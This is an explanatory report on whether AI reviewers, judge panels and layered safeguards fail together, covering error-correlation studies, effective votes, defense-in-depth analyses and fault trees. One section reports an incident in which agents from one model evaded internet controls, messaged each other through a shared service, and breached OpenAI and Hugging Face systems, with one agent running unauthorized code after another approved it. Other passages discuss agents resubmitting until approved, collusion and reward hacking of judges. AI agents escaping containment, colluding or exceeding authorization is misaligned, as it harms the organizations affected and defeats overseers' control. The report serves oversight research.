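Whoever sets the test that a reviewer applies can also largely determine the result. US nuclear sites must show that they can defeat an attack of a specified size, and Bunn describes setting that size as a political process that balances the operators' costs against the remaining risk. Regulators raised the requirement for power plants in 2003, but reportedly to far fewer attackers than took part in the attacks of 11 September 2001. An honest and well-paid inspector could therefore pass a site that a larger group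 would overrun. Similarly, one of the computer models that sites used did not explicitly represent shirking by guards, so adding guards always improved the result.

Bunn wanted people independent of the guard force to design the mock attacks, because guards would be unlikely to take seriously the idea that they might shirk. The same reasoning suggests that the engineer who signs off on database changes should not choose the cases that an auditor examines. Giving the auditor full access to the live database would solve that problem but add another person who could leak or damage its contents. A read-only copy of the command log would be safer, provided someone other than the agent's developers produces it.

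## When the second reviewer is another AI model

Two AI models that never see each other's verdicts can't defer to each other as radiologists do, but they can still make the same mistakes, either because their makers built them in similar ways or because some requests would mislead almost any model. The company in the running example chose reviewers from different makers to avoid shared mistakes. Most of the evidence on how much that helps comes from exam questions and grading tasks, not from reviews of database changes.

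### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they measured how often both picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among each question's three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

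Random choice is a low baseline for agreement between mistaken models, because wrong options are rarely equally plausible. If 70% of mistaken models would pick one option, 20% another and 10% the last, two models that erred independently would still agree 54% of the time. Much of the agreement could therefore come from the questions. A company that relies on two models is still at risk, because a request that leads one reviewer to a wrong verdict will probably mislead the other.

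This measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong at the same time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built one that includes it. Two unrelated models that each get 90% of questions right will both be right on 81% of them by chance, so raw agreement reveals little. Their measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

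CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would. The maximum is 1.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy (correlations between 0.35 and 0.65). For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the test (41% against 51%). In the running example, the reviewers should therefore differ from the agent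 as well as from each other. If Reviewer A resembles the agent, it may approve the agent's mistakes because it would have made them too.

Both groups found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' data, this held even for models with different makers and architectures. Questions that every model gets wrong could explain part of the trend. Suppose 2% of a test's questions have a wrong reference answer, so that two models are always marked wrong on them, and the models err independently on the rest. If each gets 20% of the sound questions wrong, their error correlation is 0.07. If each improves until it gets only 2% of them wrong, the correlation rises to 0.49, although the models are no more alike. Questions that are too hard for every model have the same effect.

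The improved pair is still better, since the share of questions that both models get wrong falls from 5.9% to 2.0%. But assuming independence becomes more misleading as models improve. Multiplying the two error rates underestimates joint errors by a factor of 1.3 for the weaker pair and 13 for the stronger one.

### Nine judges, about two votes

With more than two reviewers, a common summary is the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent reviewers whose average would be as reliable as that of the actual panel. Suppose there are k reviewers whose errors all have variance v, and the mean correlation between two reviewers' errors is r. The variance of their average is v(1 + (k−1)r)/k. For n independent reviewers, it would be v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

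effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k−1)r)

As k grows, this approaches 1/r, so correlation puts a ceiling on the panel however many reviewers join it:

| Mean error correlation r | 2 reviewers | 9 reviewers | Unlimited reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 9 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and their most common label was the reference answer. The mean error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. The first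 five judges accounted for nearly 2.0 of those votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same label, they were wrong 9% of the time. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, whereas Kohli's simulation of independent judges predicted about 94%. The best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

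The best single judge is a high standard to compare voting against, because a company can identify that judge only with reference answers. The nine judges averaged 67.5%, so voting scored 4.5 points higher than a randomly picked judge would on average.

The effective number of votes describes an average and can understate how well a veto works. Two reviewers with an error correlation of 0.391 count as 1.4 votes. But if each misses 10% of harmful changes and either can block, they jointly miss 4.5%, so the second reviewer stops more than half of the harmful changes that the first misses.

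Kohli also estimated that panels of ten people would amount to between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the models. This comparison is weak because Kohli simulated the panels by drawing ten labels for each pair of sentences according to how the hundred people had answered, rather than following ten real people through the questions. That treats people as interchangeable, but colleagues with the same training might share more errors. The reference answer was also the people's own most common label, so the hundred people could never all be wrong at once, whereas the nine models could. A high count doesn't show that a panel is accurate either, because random mistakes are independent and so raise the count.

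### Mistakes or a different opinion

A more basic objection is that some of these "errors" may not be mistakes. Kohli drew a third of the sentence pairs from those on which people disagreed most. If 45 people say that one sentence implies another and 40 say that it neither implies nor contradicts it, a model that agrees with the 40 has arguably done nothing wrong. Nine models that agree with the 40 may simply interpret the sentences the same way. When all nine models were marked wrong, about half of their labels were "contradiction", though this was the reference answer for only a sixth of all pairs. That could reflect a shared flaw or just a looser definition of contradiction.

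Disputed labels may account for some of the correlation, but two of Kohli's results indicate that they don't account for most of it. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges still amounted to only 2.7 independent votes. On RewardBench, a test with fixed answers about which of two responses is better, they amounted to 2.0.

Tests with expert answers give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that legal specialists had checked. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. Shared errors and weak models both lowered the vote's score; the worst model scored 58%. Among the hardest questions, two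 depended on a document that none of the models had received, and one contained an error.

Another way to avoid disputed labels is to ask about future events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures aren't comparable with Kohli's, because it defines error as the forecast minus the outcome. By that definition, two forecasters who correctly give a 50% chance of heads for every toss of a fair coin would have errors with a correlation of 1.

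Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, show how much the answer depends on what one measures. They put questions from the same three collections that Kohli used to 32 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and calculated the panel's effective size in three ways:

| What they measured | Effective size of the 32-judge panel |
|---|---|
| How often judges miss the most common human label, and miss it together | 2.0 to 2.2 votes |
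| How closely the panel's mix of labels matches people's mix | 2.3 to 3.8 people |
| How many different ways the judges depart from people's mix | 4.2 to 6.5 people |

The middle row shows that 32 models estimate how divided people are about as well as two to four people picked at random. The bottom row measures variety, which does not guarantee accuracy. Li and colleagues construct a panel whose variety rises while its match with people's answers gets worse. The top row is the relevant one for a company that needs a single verdict on each database change, and in that row 32 newer models did no better than Kohli's nine.

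### Why models err alike

Researchers suspect several causes, of which common ancestry has the most direct support. Kim and colleagues used a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by 6.6. One pair on Helm, a vision model and the text model it was based on, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

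But ancestry can't explain most of the similarity. On Helm, models from different companies agreed about 60% of the time, and sharing a company added only 2.2 points. In Kohli's panel, the mean correlation was 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. Li and Hai (2026) tested 28 models in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* and could not tell whether being in the same family mattered after adjusting for ability and task. Manrique and colleagues found that models grouped by ability more than by maker, with Claude Opus closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet.

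Shared training text is a plausible cause of shared mistakes, but there is little direct evidence for it. Most large models learn from much of the public internet, so a common misconception there could affect them all. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests shared training text, similar architectures and similar training on human feedback as explanations, but tests none of them. Testing the effect of training text properly would require training otherwise identical models on separate collections of text and comparing their mistakes.

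Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested a related idea, that models lacking a piece of knowledge that others have should fail together on the questions that need it. Across 24 models, Ali found little sign of this beyond the effect of overall skill. The largest remaining pattern was one small model's preference for certain answer letters. This doesn't rule out gaps that all the models share, because a question that every model misses shows no difference between them. But it suggests that models differ more in how much they know than in which subjects they know. If so, mixing them would add little complementary knowledge.

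Models may also share errors because some developers train new models on text that existing models wrote. The evidence for this is only circumstantial. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Outsiders can't tell from this figure whether one model learned from the other or both came from a common source.

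Judges clearly overrate models that resemble them, but it is less clear that they do so because they like the style. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* supports the style explanation by citing a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, in which models favored text from related models even when people rated it no better. A judge may also accept a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues showed that this is enough to distort marks. They removed any effect of style by using one model's multiple-choice answers as the answer key for the others, and models weaker than the one that supplied the key were still overrated.

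Finally, some questions may be hard for every model, as in Eckhardt and Lee's account of separately written programs. Kohli attributes only 7% of the panel's shortfall to shared difficulty, or 14% with a finer breakdown. But Kohli measured a question's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it, which need not match how hard it is for models, so the true share could be much larger.

### When a panel still helps

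Two or three effective votes are still better than one. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel at Amazon that outperformed every member. Its 21 judges, seven models with three prompts each, checked whether product descriptions supported claims such as "color: silver". The majority matched the reference answer 95.0% of the time, while accuracy across the seven model families ranged from 76% to 93%. The mean error correlation was 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes.

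The panel's lead over its best member is less certain than it looks, because the panel helped set the reference answers. Each product description came with a label from the software that had generated it. In 89% of cases, the panel's majority agreed with that label and the researchers accepted it without review, so the panel automatically counted as right. An expert later checked 400 of these cases and found 12 wrong labels. Correcting for these errors would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93%, and could raise the score of a judge that had disagreed with the majority.

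Choosing panel members that complement each other may help more than adding members. Li and colleagues began with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and tried every replacement of one or two. In all eight cases, they found a panel that was 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate and 25% to 56% more varied. The models they removed ranked in the top six individually, and those they added ranked between 15th and 32nd. A weaker judge with different errors can improve a panel more than a stronger judge that duplicates another member. But they chose and scored the panels on the same questions, after searching thousands of combinations, so the small gains in accuracy could be partly luck. The rise in variety is probably too large for that.

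That search also required human labels. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared errors without any labels from the task. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. If the answers share phrasing and structure, the second adds little to the size of the compressed file:

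distance = (C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / larger of C(x) and C(y)

C(x) is the compressed size of answer x, and C(xy) is the compressed size of both answers in one file. Long answers or unusual characters can also affect this distance, so the researchers repeated the calculation with the bytes scrambled and removed the part of the distance that the scrambled versions predicted.

Pairs of models that were further apart on the resulting measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. The average correlation was a modest −0.22 after adjusting for ability and similarity of meaning, and about half as strong when the researchers used better tools to judge meaning.

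They then picked the 200 most diverse panels from the half a million possible groups of five. Under majority vote, these panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from equally able panels. Correct answers rose from 71.6 to 72.4, and on the remaining questions no answer won a majority. When four of the five members had to agree, the diverse panels answered fewer questions but were no more accurate on those they answered. Nobody has shown that the method helps two reviewers who can each veto a change.

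How a panel of judges combines its votes can matter as much as which models are on it. Li and Hai set the number of approvals required according to how serious it is to let a bad item through compared with blocking a good one. Their rule cut the expected loss by 16% compared with majority voting. About four-fifths of that reduction came from weighing the two errors by their seriousness, and the rest from modeling the correlation between judges.

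No voting rule can correct an error that every judge makes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that averaging reduces the mistakes of individual judges but keeps the ones they all share, which a model trained to score well with the panel could learn to exploit.

### What a different vendor, prompt or method buys

Asking the same model to review an item again adds almost nothing. Li and Hai tested 28 models on four tasks that required approving or rejecting items, including a code review in which nearly half the programs contained a planted fault. Repeated verdicts from one model were nearly identical, and a majority of three was hardly better than a single verdict.

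Li and Hai's study is the closest to the running example, since their judges had to approve or reject. They assume that a score lies behind each verdict, and report a correlation of about 0.6 between these scores for bad items when the models came from different families. For two reviewers that each miss 10% of bad items, this corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.3. The table applies the two-channel formula to this figure and others. Gorbett and colleagues' figures come from probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written verdict.

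| Second reviewer | Error correlation | Both miss, if each misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% |
| Same model again, Li and Hai | close to 1 | close to 10% |
| Same family, Kohli | 0.44 | 4.9% |
| Different family, Kohli | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Same family, Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Different family, Gorbett and colleagues | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Different family, Li and Hai | about 0.3 | about 4% |
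| Independent | 0 | 1% |

These correlations may not carry over to harmful database changes. If they do, adding a different model cuts misses by half or more, and choosing one from another family removes up to one further percentage point. Even that further gain may not appear, because in Gorbett and colleagues' data, pairing across families lowered shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims with one type of probe but raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A second vendor does protect against failures that these tests leave out, such as an outage at one company or a bad update to its model.

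Changing the prompt seems to help less than changing the model. In Scarinci and colleagues' study, using three models with one prompt each scored 91.8%, while using one model with three prompts scored 89.9%. Li and colleagues reordered the answer options for one judge at a time, which changed some of its labels. In 86 of 91 comparisons, the new labels were closer to the rest of the panel's than randomly changed labels would have been. Kohli found that asking the judges to reason step by step made matters slightly worse, raising the mean correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

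A reviewer that works in a different way can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary model judges with two "decision models", which assign probabilities to a fixed set of answers and write no explanation. On the errors about which one decision model, Jev, was most confident, the ordinary judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

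The reference answers were human ratings, so unstated rating habits could account for part of this overlap. Perplexity built the Decider from a Qwen language model, so it is also less different than it seems. When Rao and Callison-Burch simulated sending the decision models' uncertain cases to an ordinary judge, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. The decision models' main advantage was price, since the ordinary judges cost at least 16 times as much.

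Gorbett and colleagues found something similar with probes. Pairs of probes jointly accepted 9% of false claims, compared with 13% for the models' written verdicts, but only because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated, at 0.28 compared with 0.25. A new method could therefore reduce the two database reviewers' joint misses without making them more independent, and that reduction would still make it worth adopting.

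## Whether layers of AI safeguards fail together

Reviewer models are usually one of several protections around an AI system. Developers also filter the system's inputs and outputs, monitor how people use it after release, and train it to refuse harmful requests. These protections differ from each other more than two reviewer models do, so there is more reason to hope that they fail on different occasions.

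### The case for layers

People favor layering safeguards, also known as defense in depth, because every known safeguard sometimes fails. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes four layers. Training makes a model less willing or less able to do harm. Filters around the finished product block dangerous requests and answers. Monitoring after release helps detect misuse. Finally, society can prepare to withstand harm that gets past the other three. The report compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up.

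Dung and Mai add that catastrophic risks call for a failure probability far lower than any single technique can offer, because hardware breaks and the people who write safety code make mistakes. They also see value in keeping techniques in reserve, so that a developer whose models began to resist being shut down could switch to another training method.

Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten tries got past the safeguards of major models released between April 2024 and July 2025 about half the time, though the rate had been falling. If the tries were independent and equally likely to work, each would succeed about 7% of the time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes progress on layered safeguards alongside a high rate of successful attacks. These success rates don't show how often the layers fail together, since one good layer could produce the same rate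 as several weak ones that fail separately.

### Seven techniques and seven conditions

Dung and Mai looked for overlap among alignment techniques, which are methods for making an AI system behave as its developers intend. They chose seven:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training moves the model toward highly rated ones.
- AI feedback: another model does the rating, guided by written principles.
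- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor labels examples for a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger one learns to do better than its labels.
- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or suppress them.
- Scientist AI: a proposed kind of system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
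- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems, trains a better system on the combined result, and repeats the process.

They then asked which of seven conditions could defeat each technique:

- High cost: the technique makes a system so expensive or so much less capable that developers skip it.
- Capability jumps: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden leaps.
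- Early deception: a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check each other cooperate against the people in charge.
- Emergent misalignment: training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- Hard evaluation: judging an answer is about as difficult as producing it.
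- Dangerous generalization: a model behaves well in training but not in unfamiliar situations.

Their verdicts were as follows:

| Technique | High cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | holds | fails | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| AI feedback | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
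| Weak-to-strong | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Debate | unclear | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Representation engineering | holds | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| Scientist AI | fails | unclear | holds | unclear | holds | holds | holds |
| Iterated amplification | fails | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | fails |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training take little extra work because they fit the way developers already build models. A model learns most of its abilities from text, and developers then use these techniques to adjust its behavior, so all three depend on good ratings or labels. People can't rate an answer that is far beyond their understanding, and a rating model may be unable to judge a much more capable successor. A model that already pretends to share its developers' aims will give raters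 what they reward. Five of the seven conditions can defeat all three techniques at once, so a developer who uses all three has less protection than the number of layers suggests. Human feedback avoids collusion only because it involves no second AI system.

In the running example, the makers of the agent and of both reviewers probably all used feedback training. If one of those five conditions arose, it could lead the agent to propose harmful changes and both reviewers to approve them.

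Dung and Mai consider debate and representation engineering the most promising affordable pair of safeguards. Debate could expose early deception, because each side gains by revealing the other's dishonesty. Representation engineering works on a model's internal activity and doesn't need anyone to judge the model's answers, so it could still work under most of the conditions that make debate fail. Only dangerous generalization makes both fail. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or whether developers could add it to their usual training.

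In the same table, high cost is the only condition under which both Scientist AI and iterated amplification fail. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could bear the cost of such techniques more easily than competing companies. Scientist AI and representation engineering look even better together, since at least one of them works under every condition listed. But cost differs from the other conditions, because adding a cheap technique doesn't make an expensive one affordable. A company that skipped Scientist AI to save money would be left with only representation engineering.

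The table records Dung and Mai's judgments, not measurements, and they call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Their verdicts don't always match their text. For example, they warn in the text that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table lists it as safe from both. "Fails" means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under a given condition, so two techniques could each fail in 5% of cases under the same condition, but in different cases. The table identifies possible shared causes of failure, but doesn't estimate how likely each condition is or how often techniques would fail together.

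### Measured layers

Dung and Mai's table covers training techniques and leaves out protections that surround a finished model. Later experiments have tested these protections, and they give some support to combining layers that work differently. Yang found that two model judges often missed the same harmful actions. When Yang instead paired a judge with the layer of fixed rules, the pair missed 1.3% of harmful actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

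An independent layer can still miss too many harmful actions. The rule layer missed 53% of them on a set of cloud and infrastructure tasks that its rules weren't written for. Improving the layer didn't necessarily help the whole stack. An extra set of rules reduced the layer's own misses by a fifth, but caught only actions that panels of three judges already caught.

Yang's tests detected no correlation between the rule layer and the judges, but the data were too few to establish independence. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every layer missed most cases, the rule layer's overlap with the judges was about halfway between the level expected from independent layers and complete overlap.

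In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked seven layers of safeguards around an older language model with weak safety training. One layer, a separate model that classifies requests and answers, provided almost all the protection. It let through 3% of attacks by itself, while all seven layers together let through 2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

They therefore repeated the test without that layer. When they attacked each of the other six layers separately, 47% of the harmful requests got past every one. When they attacked the six together, 57% got through. The stack still did better than its best single layer, which let through 65%, but by less than half the improvement expected from the separate attacks.

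Chance probably explains part of the gap. Each attack involved some luck, and a request counted toward the 47% only if six separate attacks all succeeded, whereas one success was enough against the assembled stack. For example, results from the separate attacks suggested that one pair of layers would let through 65% of attacks, but together the two let through 72%, the same as the better layer alone.

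Adding layers also made the system refuse more harmless requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven layers separately, 60 of 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one layer, but the assembled stack refused 83. Some layers change the text or instructions the model receives, so together they caused refusals that none had caused alone. Testing each layer separately therefore underestimated both kinds of error.

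Much of the overlap between the layers' failures came from differences between requests, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict. Adjusting for how easily the unprotected model complied with each request removed 71% of the correlation among the six weaker layers. On a model with stronger safety training, the same adjustment removed only 34%.

### Searching for approval

Reviewers' average error rate on a fixed set of cases can badly understate the risk when something tries many outputs and keeps the one that passes. Suppose the two database reviewers jointly miss 0.5% of harmful changes, and the agent rewrites a rejected change until they approve it. If each version is an independent draw, the chance that at least one of a hundred gets through is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. With a joint failure rate of 2.5%, it is 92%. Real versions of one change resemble each other, which could make the chance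 much lower, but an agent that learns from each rejection could raise it. The agent may do this without intending harm, because it has learned to keep trying until somebody accepts its work.

Judges that give scores have a similar problem. Suppose several judges score K candidate answers, and a program picks the one with the highest average. Each average is the answer's true quality plus the judges' average error. Since averaging keeps the errors that all the judges share, picking the highest score favors answers that the whole panel overrates. If every judge gives too much credit for confident wording, for example, the winner is likely to be confidently worded.

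Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab derive a limit on this effect in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Let v be the variance of the panel's average error, which is the variance of one judge's error divided by the effective number of votes. On average, the winning score then exceeds the answer's true quality by at most:

√(2v ln K)

The limit leaves out any error that is the same for every candidate, because such an error can't change which one wins. To prove the limit, let z₁ to z_K be the candidates' average errors, and let λ be any positive number. Then e^(λ × largest z) is at most the sum of the K terms e^(λz). If the errors are normally distributed, each term averages e^(λ²v/2), so the largest error averages at most (ln K)/λ + λv/2. Choosing λ = √(2 ln K / v) minimizes this bound and gives the formula.

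As an example, let each judge's error have a standard deviation of one point, and take nine judges with Kohli's mean correlation of 0.39, or about 2.2 effective votes:

| Candidates K | One judge | Nine judges, r = 0.39 | Nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.1 points | 1.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 2.1 points | 1.0 points |
| 10,000 | 4.3 points | 2.9 points | 1.4 points |

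Squaring the number of candidates raises the limit by only 41%, so it takes many more candidates to do as much damage as correlation does. Nine correlated judges with ten candidates have about the same limit as nine independent judges with 13,000. On average, the winner's true quality can also fall short of the best candidate's by up to twice the limit.

The formula also holds for errors that aren't normally distributed, as long as large errors are at least as rare as they would be under a normal distribution with variance v. A rare flaw that makes every judge greatly overrate one kind of answer could break this assumption, and a long search is likely to find such a flaw. If the search uses earlier scores to choose its next candidate, large errors must also stay this rare given all the earlier candidates and scores. Training a model to score well with the judges could easily violate that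 condition.

Afrin and Shihab checked the formula in simulations with 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of candidates. The winning score's average excess was at most 56% of the formula's limit, so the formula can be quite pessimistic when its assumptions hold.

Afrin and Shihab also had five real judges score 32 answers to each of 120 math problems, all written by a small model that was usually wrong. The answer with the highest average score was correct for 10% of the problems, though about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. Panels of five still picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, and none of the more elaborate ways of combining scores was reliably better than a plain average. Afrin and Shihab also derived a guarantee that needs no assumption about how rare large errors are, but it was too loose to be useful. They estimate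 that tightening it would take about 100,000 pairs of answers, and they had 80.

People who attack AI systems try many inputs and keep those that work, so a layer's miss rate depends on who is searching and how. The layer that let through 3% of attacks in Alotaibi and Ahmed's main test let through 19% of a second kind, even though the second attack tried only about a thirtieth as many candidates. A company that had tested with only the first kind of attack would have greatly overestimated its best layer.

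In the running example, the company could shorten the search by limiting how often the agent may resubmit a rejected change. It could also hide the reviewers' scores from the agent and send repeated rejections to the engineer. With these measures, a legitimate change would take longer to get approved after a mistaken rejection.

### Many copies of one agent

In July 2026, OpenAI models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity tests. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from many agents running the same unreleased model. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they could all reach the same service for installing software. They used it to exchange messages, and it gave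 them a route to the internet.

Once one agent found a weakness, others could use it too, so the controls had to withstand the most successful agent rather than the average one. Similarly, a panel of judges has to withstand the highest-scoring of many candidates.

The agents also influenced each other's decisions. One recognized that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, but did so after another agent posted an approval. Other agents refused to take part, so copies of one model did not all behave alike. But their refusals could not reliably stop the rest because, unlike the two database reviewers, none of them had a veto.

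OpenAI had other layers that might have helped, including automatic reviewers and monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but a single choice about how to run these internal tests had left them all out. OpenAI found that its usual ChatGPT setup could make the model more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in such tests, and that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both results come from tests run after the incident, when OpenAI already knew what to look for.

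Human oversight had gaps too. In late May, an internal team noticed that agents were accessing the internet, which was forbidden, and sending each other messages. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI rebuilt the shared service, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to send messages through it.

In its August statement on pacing development, OpenAI said that it had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and redesigned its controls so that breaking into one task or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet. The expanded monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

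OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Protection could then improve as models do, but the defenders might share weaknesses with the models they guard against. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns of this risk when similar models write, protect and test the same software. It cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent programs.

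## Tracing what the channels share

Comparing two reviewers' errors shows whether they fail together, but a company needs many errors to make the comparison. It can find some shared causes sooner by drawing a dependency map, which lists what each channel needs to work and what each of those things needs in turn.

### Following each dependency upstream

Suppose the company in the running example maps its two reviewers. In this table, the middle columns hold the first answers people give, and the last column holds what somebody finds by following those answers upstream:

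| What it needs | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found upstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | Feed 1 | Feed 2 | One collector program supplies both |
| Software | First maker's model | Second maker's model | One program formats change requests for both |
| Credentials | Key A | Key B | One password vault stores both |
| Power | City 1 | City 2 | Nothing shared |
| Network | Line 1 | Line 2 | Both lines leave through one company gateway |
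| Suppliers | First maker | Second maker | Unknown; both may rent servers from one cloud company |
| Updates | Prompt A | Prompt B | One release system installs both |
| Staff | Team 1 | Team 2 | One manager approves both teams' work |

No entry appears twice in the middle columns, so someone who checked only those columns would conclude that the two channels are separate. To find the collector, they would have to open Feed 2's settings and check the address it reads from.

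Almost any two computers share something if traced back far enough, so the tracing has to stop somewhere. The company should write down where it stopped, because "nothing shared" means only that nobody found a shared element up to that point.

### The smallest set of faults

Different shared parts cause different problems when they break. If the password vault goes down, neither reviewer can answer, so no change gets approved. The delay could be expensive, but the orders table survives. If the collector stalls, the orders table looks idle to both reviewers, and they approve its deletion. An engineer therefore has to pick one failure and work backward to the faults that could cause it. The resulting diagram is called a fault tree.

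Take the failure "both reviewers approve a harmful deletion". Let a be a misjudgment by Reviewer A's model and f₁ a fault in Feed 1's own server, with b and f₂ the same for Reviewer B. Let c be a stalled collector, and t a formatting program that cuts off the end of the request. (A full tree would also include the release system and the manager.) Both reviewers miss the deletion if:

(a or f₁ or c or t) and (b or f₂ or c or t)

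Either c or t satisfies both brackets by itself, so this simplifies to:

c, or t, or [(a or f₁) and (b or f₂)]

A cut set is a set of faults that is enough to cause the failure. It is minimal if removing any fault leaves a set that is not enough. The six minimal cut sets here are {c}, {t}, {a, b}, {a, f₂}, {f₁, b} and {f₁, f₂}. The set {a, c} is also a cut set, but it isn't minimal because c is enough on its own.

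The upstream column shows that one fault is enough. Without it, the company would have found only pairs and concluded that two things must go wrong at once. Giving Feed 2 its own collector removes {c}, but one fault is still enough because {t} remains until the company also fixes the formatting program.

The engineer at the console is a third channel. An engineer who sees the full command can catch a deletion that the formatting program hid from the reviewers, so {t} alone no longer causes harm. But if the engineer checks whether tables are in use on a dashboard fed by the same collector, c still defeats all three channels. If a deletion finishes in nine seconds, the engineer can't stop it in time and doesn't belong in the tree.

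### Counting faults in a panel of AI reviewers

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) applies this idea to panels of AI reviewers. Its measure is the smallest number of root faults that together reach enough reviewers to approve a change. A fault reaches a reviewer if a path on the map leads from the fault to something the reviewer uses. Each reviewer also has one private fault, so the measure can't exceed the number of approvals required.

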